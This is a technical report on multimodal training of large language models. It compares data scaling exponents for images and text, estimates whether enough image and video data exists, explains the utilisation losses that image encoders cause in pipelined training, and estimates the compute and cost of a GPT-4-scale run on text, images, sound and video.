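A mixture of experts narrows the gap between images and language. In models that activated one in 16 of their experts, the data exponents were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for images. By the same calculation, the ratio of image to language data grows as N^0.34, where N is the number of active parameters, or about 10-fold between 1 billion and a trillion. Almost all of the change came from language, because the optimal number of language tokens grew faster than in dense models. One recipe therefore suits both modalities better, but images need as much data as before.

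### Captions and language performance

Needing more data is a separate problem from interference, which was small in these models. To find the source of the interference, Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without any text slightly improved predictions of ordinary web text, while adding captioned images worsened them more than any other mixture did.

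The team then measured how far three sets of captions were from ordinary web text in meaning and style. Captions collected from the web were the closest, at a distance of 0.196. Those from a stock-photo library were at 0.215, and those rewritten by an AI model were at 0.286. Both harmed text predictions more than the web captions did.

This is good evidence that caption text causes much of the harm, but the models also had separate weights for text and images in part of each layer. Text predictions were worse when those weights were shared, so a developer who uses one set of weights for everything might see more interference from the images themselves.

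### Studies that find little or no gap

Shukor and colleagues, whose models take in images but output only text, found that model size and data should grow almost equally with compute. For their dense models without an encoder, the data exponent was 0.48 for both plain text and image captions, and 0.47 for documents that mix text and images.

The exponent was higher in the two training mixtures with the largest share of captioned images (0.47 to 0.49) than in the two with the smallest (0.42 to 0.43). Shukor and colleagues suggest that longer training helps more when image tokens are common. However, when they refitted their formula to random resamples of their runs, the exponent had a standard deviation of 0.058, about as large as the difference between the mixtures.

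The attempt to describe several modalities with one formula goes back to Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. For each kind of data, they fitted the standard scaling law, with an exponent α for parameters and an exponent β for tokens.

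"Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models" gives a formula for the loss of a model trained on two modalities. The formula averages the losses from training on each modality separately, subtracts a term for what the modalities can learn from each other, and adds terms for competition between them, which shrink with more parameters and data. It predicted that in a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens of speech and text, the benefit of learning from both would outweigh the competition, and a training run confirmed this.

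The formula for one modality also gives the best split, with b = α ÷ (α + β). For text, α is 0.18 and β is 0.22, so b is 0.45. For images, both are 0.13, so b is 0.50.

The table compares data exponents across studies, including OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) and Tencent's *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026). Chinchilla is DeepMind's 2022 study of text models. Where a study gives only the exponent for model size, the data exponent shown is 1 minus that number.

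| Study | Network | What the image loss measures | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | Dense | Image content | 0.27 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Chinchilla | Dense | – | 0.54 | – |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Dense | Image content | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Tong and colleagues | Dense | Image content | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Image content | 0.59 | 0.64 |
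| Khandelwal and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Image content and captions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shukor and colleagues | Dense | Text about images | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Text about images | 0.35 | 0.31–0.38 |
| Chen and colleagues, with encoder | Mixture of experts | Text about images | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Chen and colleagues, no encoder | Mixture of experts | Text about images | 0.57 | 0.43 |

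When the loss covers only text, image data does not clearly need to grow faster than text data, and in the Tencent study it needs to grow more slowly. When the model also predicts the image, the results range from no difference to the gap of 0.10 in Tong and colleagues' dense models.

Results for sound conflict even more. Khandelwal and colleagues found a data exponent of 0.38, but they cite SODA, an earlier study of dense audio models, which found 0.58. They suggest that their mixture-of-experts design and carefully filtered recordings may explain the difference.

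### Why the exponents differ

The task is probably the main reason. A caption mentions only a few things in a picture, while a model that generates the picture has to learn its textures, shapes and layout as well. Yan and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single set of models. For 32 × 32 pixel images, the best amount of data for completing a picture grew three to five times faster than the best amount for classifying one.

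The data exponent for images also depends on whether the model has an encoder. When Chen and colleagues removed theirs, the exponent fell from 0.54 to 0.43. Without an encoder, the language model has to learn to process images as well as text, so it benefits more from extra parameters. This drop is about as large as the gap Tong and colleagues found with a frozen encoder, so their gap might be smaller in a model that learned directly from pixels.

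Mixture-of-experts models tend to have higher data exponents than dense ones. In Shukor and colleagues' models, the exponent averaged 0.47 for dense models and 0.66 for mixture-of-experts models. N counts only active parameters, and the inactive ones add capacity at no extra compute, which may reduce the need to increase N.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers fit the curves. Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size, N, grew with compute, C, as roughly C^0.7 for text, images and video, so data would grow only as N^0.4. According to Yan and colleagues, this result overstated the value of larger models because the team read losses partway through long runs instead of training separate short ones. Developers normally lower the learning rate near the end of a run, which reduces the loss. A reading taken partway through misses that reduction, so short runs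 look worse than they are.

Wu and colleagues also read losses along their training curves, which might explain why their data exponents are so low. In their later padding experiment, they fitted the same runs in two ways and got text exponents of 0.35 and 0.42.

Even without the 2020 study, the text exponents in the table range from 0.35 to 0.59. That spread is more than twice the gap Tong and colleagues found between images and text, so comparing one study's text exponent with another's image exponent would be meaningless. Comparisons within a study are safer because most errors of method affect both modalities.

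### Can small runs predict large ones?

GPT-4's estimated compute is about 21,500 times Tong and colleagues' largest budget. Researchers have mostly tested these formulas on much smaller increases in scale. Shukor and colleagues predicted the losses of an 8-billion-parameter model with an average error of 0.6%, using a formula fitted to models of up to 4 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues predicted that a run with five times the compute would classify 46.39% of images correctly, and it classified 46.41% correctly.

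Meta used the parabola method to help choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B, extrapolating to a very large run. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) refitted Meta's published data in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* by estimating the whole loss formula at once. They concluded that the parabolas overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A parabola only approximates the true curve, and it fits worse when α and β differ or when the tested sizes are not centred on the minimum.

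Using the parabola's estimate would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute, because the loss changes little near its lowest point. In simulations, Czech and colleagues found more waste for two multimodal formulas whose exponents differ more, with 8% for SODA and 10% for Shukor and colleagues' mixture of experts.

An extrapolated exponent is therefore good enough for choosing a model size, but unreliable for forecasting how much data images will need. Small errors in the exponents greatly change the 51-fold figure. If the true exponents were 0.55 for language and 0.61 for images, the ratio would rise 11-fold by the time models reach a trillion parameters. If they were 0.51 and 0.65, it would rise 280-fold. Each exponent changes by only 0.02 in both cases, less than a third of the shift Wu and colleagues saw when they changed their fitting method.

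Tong and colleagues' results suggest that, as models grow, the data for image generation needs to grow faster than the data for text, at least with a frozen encoder. The results don't show how large the difference becomes at GPT-4's scale.

### Is there enough image, sound and video data?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated for Epoch AI that usable public text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continue, developers will have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

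The full paper, *Will we run out of data?*, also lists the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens in images and 1,350 trillion in video. These figures are rough, have no error range, and depend on the tokenizer.

A rough calculation shows how demand compares. Suppose that a 1-billion-parameter model needs 20 billion image tokens, as it would for text, and that the developer spends the whole budget on images. The starting point is then 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the best number of tokens grows from there as C^b:

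| Compute | Image tokens if b = 0.63 | Image tokens if b = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 41 trillion | 8.5 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 300 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2,500 trillion | 220 trillion |

The last row shows the compute at which the best model would have a trillion parameters, assuming an exponent of 0.63. Training that model would take more tokens than all the images and video in the estimate, but also 30 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate. At GPT-4's scale, even a run trained only on images would use about a seventh of the image stock. Developers would therefore run out of compute before they ran out of images. Yan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for models that predict raw pixels.

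Smaller models need far less image data. Tong and colleagues' mixture-of-experts exponents imply that a model the size of Reflection's Beam, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, would need about 5 trillion image tokens from the same starting point. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion text tokens. Many developers train small models for much longer than is compute-optimal because small models are cheaper to run, so they could meet the image requirement without an unusually long run.

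Good captioned images are much scarcer than images in general. Shukor and colleagues used three collections with about 3 billion captioned images in total. At 256 tokens each, they come to 0.8 trillion tokens, or 2% of the 41 trillion in the first row. Training on them a second time would at best double their value.

Video without captions is plentiful, and training on it didn't harm language performance in Tong and colleagues' experiments. But it can't replace captioned images, which the team found essential for learning to answer questions about pictures and to generate pictures from descriptions. A developer could cheaply have an AI model write the missing captions, but in the same experiments, AI-written captions improved answers about images and worsened text predictions.

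Epoch AI's table has no figure for sound. Adding one audio token for every ten of GPT-4's 13 trillion text tokens would require 1.3 trillion audio tokens, or about 9 million hours of audio at 40 tokens per second. Khandelwal and colleagues cite a public collection of a million hours of speech, so a developer would need other sources, such as the soundtracks of videos. The 6.9 million hours of video that BAAI collected for Emu3.5 would yield about a trillion audio tokens if every video had sound.

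## Why does hardware utilisation fall when modalities are mixed?

Utilisation falls because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. An encoder and a language model need different amounts of time for the same batch, and the encoder's time also varies because some samples contain many images and others none. The same number of operations therefore takes more GPU-hours.

Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DIP*, a paper on scheduling multimodal training, measured both effects on eight GPUs. They compared a 7-billion-parameter language model with a 5-billion one attached to a 2-billion image encoder, and gave each setup about the same number of operations per training step:

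| Model | Data | Time per step | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | Text | 4.07 s | 40.0% |
| Encoder and language model | Constant mix | 4.57 s | 35.1% |
| Encoder and language model | Real, varying mix | 6.79 s | 23.9% |

Adding the encoder lowered MFU by 5 percentage points, and using real data lowered it by another 11. The reported 40.3% overhead is the relative fall in MFU from both changes. The time per step, and therefore GPU-hours, rose by 67%.

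### Uneven pipeline stages

A pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest stage. Text models consist mostly of identical layers, so developers can divide them into nearly equal stages. Encoder layers are usually much narrower than the language model's and take a different amount of time, which makes equal stages harder to create.

Xue, Jiang and colleagues give an example with a 5-billion-parameter encoder and a 32-billion-parameter language model, each with 64 layers, on H800s. For a micro-batch with 8 images and 8,192 text tokens, the forward and backward passes together take 6.75 milliseconds for an encoder layer and 10.5 for a language layer. All the layers together take 1,104 milliseconds, so 16 equal stages would take 69 milliseconds each. They tried every possible division, and the best has stages of 63 to 73.5 milliseconds.

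They report that this imbalance adds 22.8% more pipeline bubbles. The figure probably includes the bubbles that a text model would have anyway. With 64 micro-batches, the first takes 1,104 milliseconds to pass through the pipeline, and the slowest stage then sets the pace for the other 63:

1,104 + 63 × 73.5 = 5,735 milliseconds

Each chip works for an average of 64 × 69 = 4,416 milliseconds of that, so it is idle for 23% of the time. With perfectly equal stages, it would still be idle for 19%. On these figures, training is only about 5% slower with uneven stages than with equal ones.

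### How one image-heavy batch delays every stage

Developers usually pack samples into micro-batches with a fixed number of tokens. This gives the language model a similar amount of work each time, but the encoder's work varies with the number of images. Xue, Jiang and colleagues describe two micro-batches of 8,192 tokens, in which each image takes 169 tokens. One contains ten images and the other contains one, with text filling the rest, so the encoder has ten times as much work on the first.

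Li and colleagues at Huawei saw the effect while training on 512 of the company's AI chips. Encoding took 200 to 300 milliseconds for micro-batches with few or no images, and more than a second for those with many images.

A small example shows how the delay spreads. Suppose a pipeline has one encoder stage and three language stages, each on one chip, and every stage normally takes 250 milliseconds per micro-batch. The third of six micro-batches is full of images and takes the encoder 1,000 milliseconds. These are the times, in milliseconds, at which each stage finishes its forward pass:

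| Micro-batch | Encoder | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| 3 (many images) | 1,500 | 1,750 | 2,000 | 2,250 |
| 4 | 1,750 | 2,000 | 2,250 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,250 | 2,500 | 2,750 |
| 6 | 2,250 | 2,500 | 2,750 | 3,000 |

If the third micro-batch had been like the others, the last stage would have finished at 2,250 milliseconds. The encoder has 750 milliseconds of extra work, and each of the three language stages waits 750 milliseconds for it, so the share of time that the chips are busy falls from 67% to 56%.

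Data parallelism causes another kind of waiting, because every group of chips must finish its samples before the groups can combine their results. *OrchMLLM* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, points out that a group can be idle while the others encode images and then be the slowest to encode sound. Suppose one group has one second of image work and three of sound, and another has three seconds of image work and one of sound. Each has four seconds of work, but if they must synchronise after each modality, they take six, so giving every group the same total work is not enough to prevent waiting.

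### Measured losses

Most studies compare their own system with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training software, which treats an encoder as extra layers at the front of the language model. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *DistTrain*, tested it on A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links between chips. Their models could both read and generate images. The table shows their results beside those for OrchMLLM and ByteDance's MegaScale-Omni:

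| System | Model size (parameters) | Chips | MFU with Megatron-LM | MFU with the new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistTrain | 9 and 15 billion | Up to 1,296 A800s | 19–32% (calculated) | 52–55% |
| DistTrain | 72 billion | 1,172 A800s | 46% (calculated) | 54.7% |
| OrchMLLM | 84 billion | 2,560 H100s | At least 13% (calculated) | 41.6% |
| MegaScale-Omni | 72 billion | 128 GPUs, type not named | – | 17.0–38.2% |

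The calculated figures are each system's MFU divided by its reported advantage over Megatron-LM. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues highlight a fall in MFU from about 50% in text-only training to about 20% in multimodal training, but the 50% comes from a different study. MFU also fell much less for their largest model, probably because the language model accounted for most of the computation. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to a model of GPT-4's size.

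With seven image samples for every three text samples, MegaScale-Omni's MFU rose from 17.0% to 38.2% as Xue and colleagues at ByteDance increased the maximum sequence length. This may be because a longer sequence holds more samples, so the differences between them average out. However, longer inputs lowered the reported MFU in Reflection's text-only training of Beam.

The ByteDance team used real production data and reports a "17% MFU gap" between real and synthetic data, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative loss. Based on the team's best result of 38.2%, MFU on synthetic data would be about 55% if the gap is in percentage points and about 46% if it is relative. Either way, tests on uniform synthetic batches make multimodal training look more efficient than it is on real data.

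Not all idle time in a multimodal run comes from mixing modalities. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimus*, found that chips were idle for more than 48% of the time when ByteDance trained a model with over 100 billion parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs. They traced most of this to causes that also affect text training:

| Cause of idle time | Share of each training step |
|---|---|
| Communication for data parallelism | 12.2% |
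| Communication for tensor parallelism | 11.2% |
| Filling and emptying the pipeline | 14.2% |
| Other pipeline waiting | 8.7% |

The last row includes most of the waiting caused by uneven stages, but also ordinary pipeline delays, so the encoder probably accounted for less than a fifth of the idle time.

### Remedies and their trade-offs

A developer can give the encoder its own chips, as DistTrain does, and choose how many to use based on its workload. In the small example, a second encoder chip would halve the encoder's times and let the last stage finish at 2,250 milliseconds instead of 3,000. The job would use five chips instead of four, but total chip time would fall by 6%. DistTrain also moves image decompression to separate servers, which cut the wait for data from seconds to milliseconds per training step.

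A fixed division of chips among modalities suits only one mix of data. One of ByteDance's runs began with equal amounts of images and text and gradually moved to 13% images, 74% sound and 13% text. Chips reserved for images at the start would have had much less work by the end.

*Addressing Variable Heterogeneity in Distributed Multimodal Training with Entrain* (Jang and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that a fixed division of chips between the encoders and the language model is enough if the developer bases it on a large batch. The ratio of encoder work to language-model work varies widely between samples, but in their datasets the overall ratio was stable enough to set the division once a batch contained 256 samples. This follows from the law of large numbers, but it holds only while the mix of data stays the same, so ByteDance's changing mix would require a new division.

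Another remedy is to run the encoder in the gaps when the language model's chips would otherwise be idle. Many of these gaps are very short. In Feng and colleagues' runs, those caused by tensor parallelism lasted about 0.3 milliseconds, while a forward pass through one layer of a 22-billion-parameter encoder took 1.4 milliseconds. Their system, Optimus, therefore splits each layer into smaller operations. On 3,072 GPUs, it trained that encoder with a 175-billion-parameter language model 20.5–21.3% faster than the baselines. But it bases its schedule on a measured workload, so the schedule fits less well when the number of images changes.

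Li and colleagues' system, Mpipe, uses the longer gap at the start of each batch, when later pipeline stages have nothing to do yet. Every stage gets a copy of the encoder and processes some of the images during that gap. If a chip has E seconds of encoder work and a gap of w seconds, the delay is:

**Delay = max(0, E − w)**

The encoder causes no delay as long as its work fits in the gap. An image generator can't use the gap this way because it needs the language model's output to start.

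Running encoders early also takes memory, because the chips must keep the encoder's intermediate results, called activations, until the backward pass. In Huawei's example, an encoder layer's activations took 1.63 GB, almost as much as a language layer's 1.79 GB, although its parameters took only about 0.01 GB, compared with 4.95 GB for the language layer.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BIGMAC*, compare how many micro-batches of encoder activations the chips at the first pipeline stage must hold. With M micro-batches and P pipeline stages, the numbers are:

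- M ÷ P if the encoders process the whole batch before the language model starts
- P if the encoder is the first stage of the pipeline
- 3 with their own system, BigMac

With 64 micro-batches and four stages, these come to 16, 4 and 3. BigMac runs the encoder only slightly ahead of the language model and does each encoder backward pass as soon as possible, which frees the memory. BigMac was 8–10% faster than Optimus on 128 H800s. Optimus ran out of memory when the batch exceeded eight samples per GPU. When the model included a 20-billion-parameter image generator, Optimus ran out of memory at every batch size.

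MegaScale-Omni also spreads encoders over all the chips and runs them shortly before the language model needs their output. When Xue and colleagues at ByteDance moved the encoders back to the front of the pipeline, throughput fell by 53–61%.

Software can also move samples between chips or change their order. DistTrain's reordering raised MFU by only 3–11%. The gain may be limited because reordering helps mainly when the encoder has capacity to spare. In the small example with one encoder chip, the encoder has 2,250 milliseconds of work in any order, and the last stage finishes at 3,000 milliseconds wherever the image-heavy micro-batch goes. With two encoder chips, moving that micro-batch to the end lets the last stage finish at 2,125 milliseconds instead of 2,250.

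OrchMLLM moves data between groups of chips before the image, sound and language phases, so that every group has a similar amount of work in each phase. In the earlier example, each group would do two seconds of image work and two of sound, and finish in four seconds instead of six. This doesn't change what the model learns, because the software adds up the weight corrections from all the groups anyway. The balancing requires extra communication between chips. In MegaScale-Omni, balancing samples across larger groups of GPUs raised throughput by up to a third, but exchanging the data took 738 milliseconds with a group of 128.

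Jang and Chowdhury's system, Entrain, lets the encoder and the language model process different samples in the same micro-batch. It spreads the encoder's work evenly across micro-batches, then moves some of the language model's work from overloaded micro-batches to later, lighter ones. Its throughput was up to 40% higher than that of DistTrain and DIP, but the tests used language models with only 1 and 3 billion parameters.

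### Why the speedups are hard to compare

Li and colleagues compared Mpipe with their own imitation of DistTrain, because DistTrain's developers had not released the code. Mpipe was 1.21 times as fast as that imitation on 512 chips, and 2.70 times as fast as a Megatron-style baseline on eight chips. The two tests used different baselines and different models, so they don't show how the gain changes with scale.

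Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that BigMac was 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast as the version of DistTrain in Megatron. If that version had reached DistTrain's published 54.7% MFU, BigMac would have reached at least 88%, well above the practical ceiling of 70–80% for matrix multiplication alone. That version must therefore have run far below 54.7%, perhaps because the model was a mixture of experts with only about 3 billion active parameters. Multiplying speedups from different papers would therefore be meaningless.

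### Multimodal runs at nearly text-only speed

Some large runs lose little or no speed when images are added. *Accelerating Compound LLM Training Workloads with Maestro* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Alibaba used for its Qwen3.5 models. In tests on a model with 400 billion parameters (17 billion active) and one with 80 billion (3 billion active), both processed as many tokens per second as in text-only training.

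Alibaba achieved this by adding 12.5% more GPUs for the encoder, so throughput per GPU was about 89% of the text-only figure. MFU fell by less than 11%, because the encoder's operations also count as useful work. With Megatron-LM and no extra GPUs, throughput was about 71% of the text-only figure for the larger model and 83% for the smaller one.

Megatron-LM lost more speed on the larger model, possibly because that model used a four-stage pipeline and the smaller one used none. Yuan and colleagues argue that deeper pipelines make the problem worse. A larger language model therefore reduces the encoder's share of the total work, but may leave more chips waiting for the encoder.

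Text-only samples also make it easier to keep the encoder from delaying the language model, since the encoder's chips can work ahead while the language model processes text. According to Yuan and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 was trained with one vision sample for every nine text samples, and LongCat-Flash-Omni with one for every two. Both development teams also compared their multimodal throughput with that of text-only training. The encoder would have fewer chances to work ahead in a run made up mostly of images or video.

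Native models that take in patches directly should avoid most of the problem, because they have no separate encoder to wait for. Their image and text tokens pass through the same layers, so micro-batches with equal numbers of tokens need roughly equal work. This may be one reason Shukor and colleagues' encoder-free models trained faster. Some imbalance remains, because attention takes longer when a micro-batch contains one long sample instead of many short ones. Adding a separate image generator would also make the stages uneven again.

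### What lower utilisation costs

For a fixed number of operations, GPU-hours are inversely proportional to MFU. A fall from 40% to 30% therefore takes a third more GPU-hours. The table applies this to GPT-4's estimated 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using H100s and their 16-bit peak:

| MFU | H100-hours | Extra GPU-hours compared with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 million | – |
| 35.1% (DIP, constant mix) | 17 million | 14% |
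| 30% | 20 million | 33% |
| 23.9% (DIP, real data) | 25 million | 67% |

Alibaba's results are a better guide for a large model than DIP's test on eight GPUs. They imply that multimodal training with Maestro takes 12.5% more GPU-hours than text-only training on the same number of tokens, and that multimodal training with Megatron-LM takes 20–40% more. These figures include the encoder's operations, so adding the encoder's compute separately would count it twice.

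If OpenAI added vision after the text run, as the leak describes, lower utilisation would have affected only the vision stage of GPT-4's training. At 20% MFU instead of 34%, that stage would have taken 25 days instead of 15 and cost about $15 million instead of $9 million. If OpenAI had mixed images in from the start, lower utilisation could have slowed the whole run.

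## What would a GPT-4-scale run on text, images, sound and video cost?

Training a model of GPT-4's size on the same text plus images, sound and video would probably take 1.3 to 2 times GPT-4's estimated compute. At $2 per H100-hour, that would cost roughly $40 million to $80 million, compared with about $31 million for the text alone. The increase depends mostly on how much video the developer uses and how densely it samples the frames. A developer with a fixed budget can avoid most of the increase by training on less text.

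### What developers have disclosed

The closest known run to this one is Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model that Meta previewed in April 2025. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), it has 288 billion active parameters, 3% more than the leaked figure for GPT-4, and a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. The 6ND rule gives:

6 × 288 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² = 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

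Epoch AI gives the same figure but calls it preliminary, because Meta was still training Behemoth. Meta used about 32,000 GPUs, each running at 390 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, training would take 48 days without interruptions, or 37 million GPU-hours. Meta never released the model, and *llama 4*, a page of technical notes on the model family, says Meta abandoned it because of poor performance, so the real total may be lower.

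The other runs with enough published detail are much smaller. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two Xiaomi models, both trained on text first and then on a mixture that included images, video and sound. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the text model described in *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it trained a nearly finished version of that model on another 15 trillion tokens of text and vision data. The token counts for Meta's two smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, come from Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

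| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | Over 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 27 trillion text, 3 trillion mixed | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion text, 15 trillion mixed | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 15 billion | 26 trillion text, 22 trillion mixed | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
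| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Emu3.5 | 31 billion | 13 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

Apart from Behemoth, none of these took more than about a third of GPT-4's compute. Moonshot's newer *Kimi K3* (2026) has 104 billion active parameters and would need to train on 34 trillion tokens to match GPT-4's compute. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) reports that Moonshot trained K3's image encoder from scratch, so a full count of K3's compute would also include the encoder's training.

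Meta also disclosed that its smaller models, Scout and Maverick, took 5.0 million and 2.38 million H100-hours to train. Dividing each model's operations by its hours gives 227 trillion FLOP/s per chip for Scout and 262 trillion for Maverick, or 23% and 26% of the 16-bit peak. Behemoth's 390 trillion would be 39% if it also trained on H100s. Scout and Maverick were probably lower because, like Beam, they do little arithmetic per token. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of Meta's disclosures, cautions that multimodal training includes work that token counts don't include.

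Meta's token counts do not separate text from images. Alibaba gives a breakdown for its model in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026):

| Modality | Tokens (trillion) |
|---|---|
| Sound | 1.99 |
| Images | 0.95 |
| Text | 0.92 |
| Video with sound | 0.29 |
| Video without sound | 0.14 |

Text makes up only about a fifth of the 4.3 trillion tokens. That is very little for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so Alibaba almost certainly started from a language model it had already trained. The image, video and sound data has grown quickly, from 1.2 trillion tokens in the main multimodal stage a year earlier (*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2025) to 3.4 trillion here.

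### The formula and its assumptions

The full estimate adds attention and encoders to the 6ND rule:

**Training compute = 6 × N × (text tokens + other tokens) × (1 + attention share) + 6 × encoder parameters × patches**

**Training time = training compute ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU)**

The scenarios below keep GPT-4's leaked 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion text tokens, and differ only in what the developer adds:

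- **30% extra:** 3.9 trillion tokens of other data, the highest ratio that Wu and colleagues tested.
- **Ten million hours of video:** one frame per second at 258 tokens, plus 32 tokens per second of sound. This comes to 10.4 trillion tokens.
- **Equal amounts:** 13 trillion tokens of other data, one for every text token.

Attention barely affects the comparison if every input is 8,192 tokens long. With Llama 3.1 405B's proportions, it adds 4% to the compute for each run.

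The encoder adds even less compute. Suppose it has 1 billion parameters and processes four patches for every token it passes to the language model. It then takes 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, compared with 1.7 × 10¹² for the language model, and adds less than 1% to the total in every scenario. Training the encoder beforehand also takes little compute. Xiaomi trained a 681-million-parameter image encoder on more than 4 trillion image tokens. Even if each token represented four patches, the encoder's share of the work would be about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of GPT-4's text run. The small language model that Xiaomi trained alongside the encoder would add to this figure.

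In small models, the encoder can take more compute than everything else. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) studied language models with 158 million and 323 million parameters. Training a 27-layer image encoder together with one of them tripled the run's compute. The encoder design has about 413 million parameters, more than either language model.

### Three scenarios on GPT-4's cluster

The table leaves out attention and encoders, since neither changes the comparison much. The days assume 25,000 A100s. An MFU of 34% is the middle of the leaked range for GPT-4, and the lower MFU of 25% allows for chips waiting on encoders and uneven batches.

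| Scenario | Tokens (trillion) | Compute (FLOP) | Increase | Days at 34% MFU | Days at 25% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 13.0 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | – | 95 | – |
| 30% extra | 16.9 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 124 | 169 |
| Ten million hours of video | 23.4 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 80% | 172 | 234 |
| Equal amounts | 26.0 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 100% | 191 | 259 |

An MFU of 25% is probably too pessimistic for a model this large. Moonshot reports that it trained Kimi K2.5 at 90% of its text-only efficiency by copying the small image encoder onto every GPU and encoding all of a batch's images before running the language model. A 10% loss would lower GPT-4's MFU from 34% to about 31%, and the run with equal amounts would take 212 days.

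Even so, OpenAI could hardly have done the largest run on this cluster in 2022. At 25% MFU, it would have taken about eight and a half months, close to the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. OpenAI would have needed more chips or less data.

### The price on newer chips

On H100s the same work takes far fewer GPU-hours. These costs assume $2 an hour:

| Scenario | H100-hours at 40% MFU | Cost | H100-hours at 30% MFU | Cost |
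|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15 million | $31 million | – | – |
| 30% extra | 20 million | $40 million | 27 million | $53 million |
| Ten million hours of video | 28 million | $55 million | 37 million | $74 million |
| Equal amounts | 31 million | $61 million | 41 million | $82 million |

The costs rise in proportion to the rental price, so each would be 50% higher at $3 an hour. They cover one successful pretraining run and exclude staff, failed attempts and post-training. Xiaomi, for example, spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, about a quarter of what its pretraining would cost at $2 per H100-hour and 40% MFU.

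Newer chips may not make the run cheaper. At the speed Reflection got from its GB300s while training Beam, 25,000 of them could finish the run with equal amounts in 43 days. But each would do only 1.2 times as much work per hour as an H100 at 40% MFU, so renting GB300s would save money only if each cost less than about $2.40 an hour. If a larger model could reach 40% MFU on them, the break-even price would be about $4.55 an hour.

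None of these runs is large by current standards. Lee's count of GPT-4-sized runs implies that Microsoft's Atlanta site could train about 11 models a month on equal amounts of text and other data, if it trained them in parallel.

### Which input matters most?

The next table starts from the ten million hours of video at 34% MFU and changes one input at a time. The percentages and multiples are for total GPU time, including the time spent on text.

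| Input | Starting value | Cheaper choice | More expensive choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 1 | 0.27: −29% | 24: 10 times |
| Hours of video | 10 million | 1 million: −40% | 100 million: 5 times |
| Tokens per frame | 258 | 66: −29% | 1,024: 2.2 times |
| MFU | 34% | 40%: −15% | 25%: +36% |
| Length of video inputs, in tokens | 8,192 | – | 131,072: +27% |
| Encoder parameters | 1 billion | No encoder: −1% | 10 billion: +6% |
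| Sound tokens per second | 32 | 6.25: −4% | 40: +1% |

Frame rate, hours of video and tokens per frame can raise the total far more than they can lower it. Text makes up 55% of the starting total, so removing the video entirely would cut the total by only 45%, but there is no similar limit on how much these three factors can raise it.

These figures keep the amount of text fixed. Keeping the model's text *performance* fixed instead changes the total. With 30% extra data, the rule from Wu and colleagues gives a total of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula from Khandelwal and colleagues, whose models also generate images, gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the extra data is all images.

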